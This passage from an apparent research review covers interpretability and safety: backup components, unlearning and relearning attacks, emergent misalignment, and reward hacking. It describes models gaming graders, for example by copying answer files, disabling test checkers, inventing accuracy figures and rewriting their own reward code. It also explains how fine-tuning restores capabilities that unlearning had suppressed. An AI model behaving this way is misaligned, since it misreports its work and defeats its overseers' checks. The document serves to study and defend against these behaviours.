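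This is good evidence against one sharp threshold shared by all prompts, but weaker evidence against thresholds in general, because the lines are averages over hundreds of statement pairs. If a component switched on at a different dose for each pair, and these doses were evenly spread, the average would also be a straight line. Response curves for individual pairs would help settle this. The components were also chosen by whether their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere in the model.

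### Backups that matter only after a removal

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using a well-studied task in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads account for much of the model's performance on this task, and researchers had previously identified eight backup heads.

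Removing the three main heads reduced Mary's lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. The change in the backups' output therefore caused part of the repair.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component in any test that examines the intact model one component at a time. Their method instead measures how much the effect of ablating each component grows after the main heads are removed. Ranking components this way separated the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best ranking based on the intact model alone.

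Ahmad and colleagues looked at the same task and reached a different conclusion. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. But they define a counterweight by its slope, so a component can qualify without opposing the right answer. For example, a component that contributes 0.6 before a removal and 1.7 afterwards would also have a negative slope. The backups in GPT-2 Small behave much like this as a group. They already contributed 0.57, so they weren't fully dormant, and their response grew gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads.

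Holding a component at its normal output can't distinguish between the two accounts, because it would also stop a counterweight from relaxing. Removing the component is more informative. Suppose a main component contributes 2 to a behaviour, but removing it lowers the output by only 1 because another component, X, changes its contribution. The table shows three ways this could happen, assuming nothing else responds.

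| What X is | X before | X after main component is removed | Effect of removing X alone | Effect of removing X as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing counterweight | −1 | 0 | output rises by 1 | no further change |
| Dormant backup | 0 | 1 | no change | output falls by another 1 |
| Active backup | 0.5 | 1.5 | output falls by 0.5 | output falls by another 1.5 |

The amount of self-repair is 1 in every row, but the right fix differs between rows. Removing X as well would weaken the behaviour further if X is a backup. If X is a counterweight, removing it as well would gain nothing, and removing only X would strengthen the behaviour.

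A model can contain both backups and counterweights. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL that do the same kind of name retrieval and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Heads known to suppress the leading answer contributed 0.32 of this by suppressing it less. The remaining heads and layers contributed 0.51, and rescaling contributed the rest. The 0.51 could include the effect of unidentified counterweights, so it is an upper estimate of the net contribution of true backups.

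Gupta and colleagues also found less repair in larger models. They compared six Pythia models after removing heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, slightly more than made up for the loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, the output still fell by about 0.38. A removal that seems useless in a small model might therefore work in a larger one. However, they tested only one task, and even the largest model had some backup. In a separate test, preventing selected heads in that model from responding increased the damage by about 0.30.

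### Finding a fact and changing it

A developer who wants to remove knowledge from a model might first look for where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this helps, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that disrupts a run by adding random noise to the subject of the prompt. They assumed the fact was carried by the layers whose normal activations did most to restore the right answer.

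Hase and colleagues then edited the weights at different layers to replace each fact with a false one. The tracing results barely predicted where these edits would work best. At layer 6, the standard choice for this editing method, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

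Part of the reason may be that average edit success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

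Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. Editing a different layer can still change the model's answer by overriding what those layers contribute. If that is right, a changed answer doesn't show that the edit reached the layers that stored the fact, or that the original fact is gone.

Later studies of *unlearning*, which means training a model to lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest, disagree about how much it matters which parts of the model are updated. A survey, *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), describes experiments in which updating randomly chosen parts worked as well as updating the parts that seemed to hold the knowledge. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that other unlearning studies report a large advantage from targeting specific parts. It suggests that the advantage is real for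 factual knowledge held in MLP layers, which change little in training. The advantage may not hold for skills that depend on attention heads, because training can reorganise those heads and make an earlier map of them useless.

Researchers usually can't verify a map of where a model stores knowledge, because they don't know the true location. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing two methods for locating knowledge shows only whether they agree. It therefore provides a test model in which the researchers put the knowledge in a known location.

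### When unlearned knowledge comes back

Rephrasing a question is the simplest way to check whether unlearning extends beyond the wording used in training. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), some paraphrased questions still produced correct answers when the original questions no longer did. *Cascade* (2026) sets out a broader test of 400 supposedly forgotten facts. The prompts for each fact include the original question, a paraphrase, an indirect question, a partial clue and explicit attempts to extract the answer.

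Questions that combine several facts can be even harder to block. A model might fail to say where an author was born but still name the river that runs through her birthplace. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tried to recover forgotten knowledge without giving the model any new information. In most of the models it tested, five unlearning methods allowed more recovery on multi-step questions than on direct ones. Training on direct questions may have changed how the model answers them while leaving the fact available for other reasoning.

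In these cases the knowledge stayed in the model, and unlearning blocked one route to it but not the others. Retraining is harder to interpret, because a model that answers correctly afterwards may have recovered the old knowledge or learned it again. *BLADE* (2026), for example, introduces an unlearning method and then retrains the model on the facts it was meant to forget. Forgetting gets worse after retraining, but this doesn't show whether any of the knowledge had survived unlearning.

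In a better test, the developer splits the facts into two halves, makes the model unlearn both, retrains it on the first half, and asks about the second. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses this design and cites earlier work by Deeb and Roger, in which recovery exceeded 88% for leading unlearning methods. If the halves are unrelated, the model can't have learned the second half from the first. A useful control would be to give the same retraining to a model that was never trained on any of the facts, in case the first half reveals answers to the second.

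*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that one unlearning method had suppressed. Ten unrelated examples could hardly teach a model those abilities from scratch. More likely, unlearning had blocked access to them and fine-tuning removed the block.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three unlearning methods against 200 steps of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or a small part of the material the model was meant to forget. None was robust. The paper's own method was the most resistant to fine-tuning on Wikipedia text but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on related documents. The form of the text may matter as well as its subject, since *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a hidden cause of such failures.

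### Finding out why a behaviour returned

If a harmful behaviour is still there when a developer first tests a model after removing a component, relearning can't be the reason, because the model hasn't trained since the removal. If another component was already contributing to the behaviour in the intact model, she could have found this active backup beforehand by measuring direct effects. If the other component began to contribute only after the removal, she has to search for it in the altered model, as Gong and colleagues did. She may need to repeat the search after each removal, because each one could activate another backup.

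Suppose the behaviour disappears when the component is removed but returns after the model is fine-tuned for customer service. If the new data contained nothing like the harmful material, the model probably kept the ability and fine-tuning made it accessible again. If the data did contain such material, the model may have relearned the behaviour. To find out, the developer can repeat the fine-tuning from the same starting point without that material. If the behaviour still returns, the model didn't need to relearn it.

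A researcher can ablate the original component again in the fine-tuned model. If the behaviour stops, training has probably restored that component's role. If it continues, other components can now produce it, so repeating the original fix won't be enough.

Repeating a fix is practical only while the developer controls the model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* proposes that a company offering fine-tuning as a service could cheaply reapply its unlearning update each time a customer retrains the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't reapply the fix to their copies, so it has to keep working after whatever training they do.

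## Do models made harmful by different training data share one cause?

Fine-tuning can restore harmful behaviour that a developer had removed, and it can also produce harmful behaviour that the new training data never contained. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This is *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

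*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models did not change in this way when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material. So insecure code alone isn't enough to cause the change, and the apparent intentions of whoever wrote it seem to matter. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got a similar broad effect by training models on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance.

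These experiments suit the question of shared causes because each dataset is a repeatable route to harmful behaviour, and researchers can ask every resulting model the same questions. If two models start from the same weights, researchers can also test whether a fix built on one route transfers to the other, by extracting a direction from one model and removing it from the second. A judge model usually scores the answers, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it is also coherent.

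### The case for convergence

Early evidence favoured a shared cause. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a difference-in-means direction for each model from its misaligned and aligned answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the directions from different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Wang and colleagues report that removing one such direction made many different misaligned models more aligned.

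Two models could still produce similar directions with different components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested this by fine-tuning three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads they ranked this way, three were in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number of such heads would be about 0.001.

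However, the rankings were likely to be related anyway, because the three models began with the same weights and the researchers computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the method. As a stronger test, Haseeb and Tahir checked whether the heads affect behaviour. While each model answered questions, they replaced the outputs of its own top five heads with those of the original model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers. The random column is an average over ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

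| Fine-tuned on | No intervention | Random heads restored | Top five heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 33.5% | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 55.3% | 12.5% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 42.6% | 11.1% |

In each model, restoring the selected heads left fewer misaligned answers than restoring any of the ten random sets, and the answers were no less coherent. But the test used only nine questions, each answered 16 times. Much of the medical model's misalignment remained, so other components must contribute to it. The experiment restored each model's own five heads, so it doesn't show how much the three shared ones matter.

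Haseeb and Tahir tested those three heads separately by copying their outputs from one fine-tuned model into another. They measured how strongly the receiving model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to a fixed aligned one. On average, the copied outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own. This suggests that the heads function similarly in all three models, although they didn't check whether the swaps changed what the models wrote.

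### A direction that made another model worse

Li and colleagues compared models trained on medical and financial advice with models trained on insecure code and models trained on unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the datasets, for example by presenting the medical advice as the output of a computer program. The table gives the cosine similarity between misalignment directions, averaged over layers.

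| Training datasets compared | Base model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, financial advice | Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.77 |
| Medical advice, insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.04 |
| Financial advice, insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.18 |
| Medical advice, unpopular tastes | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.80 |
| Medical advice, medical advice as code | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.46 |
| Medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | Qwen2.5-32B | −0.12 |

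They then tested whether removing each direction would fix the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Without intervention, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned and coherent. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, while removing the code-trained model's direction from it raised the figure to 15.28%. On the transfer scale used earlier, the first intervention scores 0.71 and the second −2.41.

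It isn't clear why the second intervention made the model worse. The two directions are almost at right angles, so removing one should leave the other nearly intact. Perhaps the code direction also helps restrain harmful advice in the medical model, much as counterweights oppose a signal in other tasks. Or removing any direction that the model uses heavily might have a similar effect. The comparison had no random direction as a control, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

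Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, did include a random control in a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-32B. Removing the medical model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left them near 22%. Removing a direction taken from a code-trained model didn't remove the behaviour. In both studies, a fix taken from a code-trained model failed on a medical one, but only Li and colleagues report that it did harm.

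### Format, content and the choice of measure

These failures are compatible with Haseeb and Tahir's finding of shared attention heads, because their three datasets all consist of advice and their three models came from one base model. They didn't test code, so their result doesn't show whether code-trained models share those heads. Li and colleagues also found that advice-trained models had similar directions. But their code model's direction differed, even though they fine-tuned it from the same Olmo model as the medical and financial ones, so a common starting point isn't enough to make directions converge.

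Format may explain part of the difference. The unpopular tastes are harmless, yet in conversational form they produced nearly the same direction as dangerous medical advice, while the same medical advice written as code produced a less similar one. Content seems to matter too, because the directions from the two medical datasets were more alike (0.46) than those from medical advice and tastes written as code (−0.12). Training on code versions also produced fewer misaligned answers than training on advice versions of the same material, with an average drop of 52.5%.

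Drake and Eberstadt's measurements fit this explanation less well. They compared directions after *whitening*, which rescales activations so that directions in which they vary a lot count for less. Suppose activations vary ten times as much along the first coordinate as along the second. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Dividing the first coordinate by ten gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Most of the original similarity came from the first coordinate, which varies widely whatever the model is doing.

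After whitening, the most similar pair was insecure code and medical advice, at 0.27. The three pairs of advice datasets scored 0.04 to 0.12. Whitening reduced the similarity between financial advice and extreme sports from 0.57 to 0.04. Noise in estimating the directions can't explain such low figures, because directions from repeated training runs on the same code data had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. By this measure, each dataset has a largely separate direction, and the advice datasets don't form a group.

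Whitening would hide a shared cause if the model produced misaligned answers through one of the coordinates that vary widely, and the raw cosine could make unrelated causes look alike. Comparing code with advice is also difficult because both teams took each direction from the misaligned model's own answers. Wang and colleagues found that code-trained models more often mention a desire for control or violate privacy, while advice-trained models more often give harmful advice. Two directions could therefore differ because the answers were about different things, even if the models shared an earlier stage in producing them.

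The cause may depend on the training method as well as the data. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. When they trained only a small set of added weights, 3.4% of answers were misaligned and activations moved towards the misalignment direction. When they updated all the weights, only 0.3% were misaligned and activations moved away from it. But bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers even when they updated all the weights. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a model with little room to change adopts a general tendency it already has, because this is an easy way to fit the data, while full training can build a narrower habit of writing insecure code.

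### Does "persona" name the cause?

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment by saying that the model takes on a bad character. During pretraining, it learns to imitate many kinds of writer, some of them malicious. Training on narrow harmful data then makes it more likely to imitate a malicious writer, including on other topics. This would explain why training on insecure code has less effect when the user in the examples asks for it as teaching material, since a helpful teacher might well write it.

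Wang and colleagues found evidence of a shared cause in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction and only a few active at once. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had become most active on average across nine misaligned models, then steered with each. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Its activity rose in every misaligned model they examined, including those trained on code. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

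This is the best evidence that code and advice share a stage, and it seems to conflict with Li's failed transfer. But Wang and colleagues chose features that worked across many models, while Li and colleagues took their direction from a single code-trained model, and that direction may mix a shared component with much that is specific to code. The two teams also studied different base models, so the shared stage might exist in GPT-4o but not in Olmo.

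The toxic persona feature is more active in all the misaligned models, which is some evidence that it helps cause their behaviour. But the researchers steered against it as strongly as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less, so they may have pushed it well below its normal level. That could reduce even harmful behaviour that the feature didn't cause.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the work to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering single features made aligned models misaligned up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to near their original rates of misalignment. The team also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

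"Persona" covers several features, and different datasets activate different ones. Wang and colleagues found that training on obviously wrong advice made features linked to sarcasm more active, while subtly wrong advice did the same for one linked to understatement. Insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern of activity. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full behaviour of any fine-tuned model.

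Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation on other grounds. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each test prompt was to the training data, and found that the closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result for the best layer, and both choices tend to strengthen a correlation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that they could use activations from before the narrow fine-tuning to predict which prompts would later get misaligned answers.

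Li and colleagues argue that if fine-tuning simply switched on an evil character, models instructed to be evil should show the same pattern. Across four models, the correlation averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning but only −0.08 with an evil system prompt. But the correlations with the evil prompt varied widely, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. In Olmo, the evil prompt produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning.

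The distance result is evidence against a character that is equally present in every answer, but it is compatible with one that appears more strongly on prompts resembling the training data. A persona feature could produce the harmful answer, and the prompt's distance from the training data could affect how active that feature becomes.

Nadaf tried to find the persona before any harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. He did this for four subjects, including code, and found four-dimensional subspaces that overlapped by 51% on average, compared with less than 0.1% for random subspaces.

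When he removed this structure from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the structure to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Three models trained on different kinds of harmful advice had also changed in much the same direction. Their similarity score was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

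This is strong evidence that a structure present beforehand can produce misalignment, at least in one model. It is weaker evidence about what the structure represents, because with the subspace removed, the model also failed to learn the harmful advice it was being trained on. The intervention may have stopped it from representing any bad character, or from learning the task at all. The experiment also provides little evidence about code, because in Nadaf's runs insecure code produced no more misaligned answers than the same code framed as teaching material. That reverses the contrast that had made a persona seem necessary.

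"Persona" therefore seems a reasonable name for a partly shared stage. The name doesn't explain why models trained on code and on medical advice reach that stage differently, or why a direction taken from one fails on the other.

### Using a fix taken from one case

A developer who finds a misalignment direction in one model shouldn't assume that removing it from another will help. The direction might transfer between two models trained on bad advice, but removing another model's direction made the medical model in Li's experiment more than three times as likely to give misaligned answers. A safer approach would be to look for a direction that several misaligned models share, as Wang and colleagues did, and then test it on a model trained on a dataset that differs in both format and subject from those used in the search. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) provides datasets beyond code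 and advice, including numbers and scatology.

A fix's effect also depends on when and how the developer applies it. In Nadaf's experiments, removing the persona subspace throughout training prevented misalignment, but removing it from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may have come from other routes, or the later intervention may have been weaker.

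Steering away from a direction during training can backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50% on average over three runs. Steering with random directions left them at 15% to 19%. Drake and Eberstadt think the training compensated for the subtraction. Suppose that training would normally raise the persona signal to 3. If the experimenter subtracts 4 at every step, the model has to produce 7 to reach the same level, and it keeps producing 7 after the subtraction stops. Complete removal avoids this because the signal stays at zero whatever the model produces. When they did this while training a larger model on insecure code, 1.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction.

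Changing the training data may be a better way to block several routes. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and briefly trained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned, so training on one subject reduced misalignment caused by another. However, the model was still more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had suppressed the broad misalignment without undoing the narrow habit that first produced it.

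Experiments showing such recoveries need careful controls. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues found that an apparently rapid return to good behaviour largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the training answers. Nadaf points out that the lengths differed in data the team had generated for its own experiments, so the finding doesn't directly undermine Wang's result. But a developer who repairs a model with short, safe answers should check that she hasn't mainly taught it to answer briefly.

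## Does closing one reward exploit stop the others?

A model can also become harmful without seeing any harmful examples, if its training rewards cheating. Reward hacking means earning a high training or test score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might edit the tests that its program is supposed to pass. Each such trick is an exploit, and the weakness it relies on is a loophole.

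A developer can close a loophole, for example by making the test files read-only, which blocks the exploits that need it, but the model may find another. She can also try to weaken the model's tendency to look for loopholes, which should reduce every exploit if that tendency causes them all.

Suppose a model can solve 30% of its training problems honestly, while exploit A earns the reward 90% of the time and exploit B 60%. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the most, so the model will probably settle on A. If the developer closes A, training favours B, and honest work pays best only once she has closed both. But if the model could solve 80% of the problems honestly, closing A would be enough. So whether other exploits replace a closed one depends partly on how well honest work pays. (The model also has to hit on B by chance before training can strengthen it.)

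### Hardening the environment

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step jobs such as searching logs or speeding up a program. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain record numbers from a large log file, but it found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a small classifier. It read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never opened the classifier, and handed in an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

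Thaman then hardened the environment in four ways, first separately and then together. The table shows the share of runs with an exploit, averaged over models and tasks.

| Hardening | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through each step | 5.2% |
| Checks that the model really did each step | 4.4% |
| Fewer files the model can read | 4.1% |
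| Grader outside the sandbox, with protected files and strict format checks | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The best single measure cut exploits by 41.5%, and all four together cut them by 87.7%. The models still completed about as many tasks (82.8%, compared with 83.2% before).

If each measure had removed the same proportion of exploits regardless of the others, the four together would have left 1.3%. If models had usually switched to another exploit when one was closed, each measure would have looked weak alone, and the combination would have done far better than this estimate. The combination did only slightly better, which could mean that models sometimes switched, or just that the measures cover different exploits.

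Restricting the readable files cut exploits by 37%, although leaked answers were the main problem in only 24% of them. This is possibly because different exploits can begin with the model reading something that belongs to the grader, as in both of the runs above. Those files are then rather like a stage that the exploits share, located outside the model. Thaman's counting may also explain part of the gap. He classified each run by its most serious exploit, so leaks could have contributed to more than 24% of cases.

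These models had only 15 minutes on each task and had not trained in the hardened environment. Training there would give a model many more chances to find any remaining loopholes. Thaman also relied on fixed rules to detect exploits. He found no missed exploits when he checked 50 unflagged runs by hand, but warns that future models may use strategies the rules don't cover.

The benchmark also has harder versions of its tasks, which have the same loopholes but take more work to complete honestly. The median number of tool calls in a successful honest run rose from 12 to 23. Exploits became more common in all 13 models. In o3, for example, the rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0% on the standard tasks to 1.8% and 1.2% on the harder ones. Those two increases are too small to be reliable individually, but the overall pattern is consistent with models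 cheating more when honest work takes more effort for the same result. The absence of exploits on easy tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave on harder ones.

### Rules that leave the incentive in place

A fix can also close a loophole so narrowly that the same exploit still works with small changes. Liu, Mou and colleagues studied this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), using 72 simulated systems of rules on subjects such as airline tickets and drug patents. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to write plans that scored as highly as possible under the rules. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, another language model wrote a new rule against it, which the researchers added to the prompt for the next round.

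The researchers continued for 100 rounds in five systems. In each, the model found between 12 and 65 loopholes, and the researchers added between 12 and 58 rules. Many of the new rules addressed how an exploit was expressed but not its mechanism. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, later plans used the same exploit, adapted to the new wording.

Suppose a school is paid according to its graduation rate and raises the rate by removing weak pupils. If a rule forbids removing pupils in their final year, the school can still remove them a year earlier. Counting every pupil who ever enrolled blocks every version of the exploit, no matter when the school removes pupils or what it calls the removal, because all versions depend on removed pupils not being counted.

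The number of loopholes is also hard to interpret, because many of the 64 in the drug-patent system may be variations on one mechanism. If so, the count mostly reflects how many ways that mechanism can be worded. The rules did have some effect. Scores peaked early in most systems, and in four of the five, none of the model's plans passed in the last round.

Liu and colleagues also compared these loopholes with ones found by an evolutionary search, which combines and mutates plans without training the model. When they considered each loophole separately, both kinds needed a similar number of independent fixes to close. But when they pooled all the loopholes and closed the most common one in each of five rounds, those found by reinforcement learning survived markedly longer. So the number of fixes needed to close a loophole doesn't show whether fixes aimed at other loopholes will close it too.

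### What happens when an exploit stops paying

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tracked how models switched from one exploit to another during training. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their programs, but did not suggest this in the prompt.

In roughly the first ten steps of training, both models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the new checks. For about the next fifteen steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems. Then they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that only printed a message. Each model went through the same three phases in five repeated runs.

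The original exploit failed because the models carried it out badly, not because anyone had closed it. A closed exploit would also have earned no reward, so the study gives some idea of what may happen after a fix. The models had to learn the replacement exploit, whereas some backup components inside a model take over as soon as another component is removed.

Wu and Tang suspected that cheating returned because honest work earned too little reward. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept working honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, went back to cheating. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. The limit changed how much the models could learn from honest work without changing the exploit, so this is good evidence that a shortage of reward for honest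 work helps cause the return to cheating.

Closing the loophole throughout training worked very well in this study. When models trained without permission to overwrite the tests later got permission, Phi-4-mini overwrote them on only 2.5% of problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 1.9%, compared with 99.9% and 78.9% for the same models trained with permission. So fixing the environment can also keep a tendency from developing, although this test covered only one exploit.

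### Does learning one exploit encourage others?

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that began with flattering the user and went on to more serious cheating, such as altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Training on the early tasks led to more cheating on the later ones. Models trained on the whole series occasionally rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which they had never been trained to do. Retraining a model not to cheat on the early tasks made this tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

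In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how learning one exploit affects a model's use of others. They studied sycophancy (giving in when a user disputes a correct answer), length bias (padding answers because the scorer prefers long ones) and code gaming (passing tests without solving the problem). Training a model to exploit coding tasks raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

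A shared tendency would explain both increases, but general damage from training might explain part of them, because a model that had become less confident in its answers would also give in more often. A useful control would be a model trained for just as long on code without exploits.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that something broader than a single trick can spread. It uses arithmetic puzzles in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks it. The model can cheat by changing the target or by making the checker accept any answer.

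The researchers first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of the puzzles, almost always by disabling the checker. Without the fine-tuning, the same model didn't learn to cheat.

Khalifa and colleagues then tested the model on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and looked only at solutions that passed the visible tests. Cheating accounted for 3% of these solutions before training and 38% after. But here the model cheated by writing the expected answers into its program, so protecting the checker would not have stopped it. They conclude that models learn a general disposition to exploit the scorer. The evidence fits, but the model may also have become worse at honest programming, which would also raise the share of cheating. A language model identified the cheating,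 and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.

Skill at finding loopholes can also transfer to new rule systems. Liu and colleagues trained a model only on rule systems based on real regulations, then tested it on invented ones. At its best checkpoint, it found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than a model trained directly on the invented systems. Picking the best checkpoint makes the result look stronger, and a model that is good at finding loopholes may not be inclined to use them. But a model that has learned to search for loopholes is more likely to find another when a developer closes one.

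### Using one detector for several exploits

Beigi and colleagues also trained a detector for each exploit. It reads the activations of the reward model (the network that scores answers during training) and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The developer then replaces the ordinary reward R with

R × A^γ

where γ sets how severe the reduction is. With γ = 2, a suspicious answer with A = 0.2 keeps only 4% of its reward, while one with A = 0.9 keeps 81%.

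A detector trained on sycophancy worked fairly well on length bias, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77 (0.5 is chance). Detectors transferred less well between code gaming and the other exploits, in either direction, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62.

The table shows how well each detector prevented exploits during training, calculated from the published results for Llama 2 7B. For example, ordinary reinforcement learning doubled sycophancy from 36.2% to 72.4%. With the detector trained on length bias, sycophancy rose only to 42.1%, so the detector prevented 84% of the rise.

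| Detector trained on | Rise in sycophancy prevented | Rise in answer length prevented | Rise in code gaming prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 94% | 85% | 23% |
| Length bias | 84% | 93% | 17% |
| Code gaming | 49% | 51% | 73% |

The bottom row seems to show a fair amount of transfer, which is odd because that detector can barely recognise the other two exploits. Another of Beigi's experiments, on Llama 3.1 8B, suggests a reason. A detector trained with randomly chosen negative examples had an average AUC of only 0.58, yet by the same calculation it prevented 55% of the rise in sycophancy, 52% of the rise in length and 33% of the rise in code gaming. Perhaps any detector that reduces rewards weakens the pressure on the model to change, just as a general push towards refusal weakens unrelated jailbreaks. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is rough, but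 when measured against this weak detector's results, only sycophancy and length bias show clear transfer.

Learning to exploit code increases sycophancy, even though a detector for one hardly recognises the other. These findings are compatible because the detector is applied to the reward model, not to the model that is cheating. A network that scores prose may represent flattery and padding similarly, while a tampered test resembles neither. A tendency shared by all three exploits would be in the model being trained, which this detector doesn't examine.

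### Penalties and concealment

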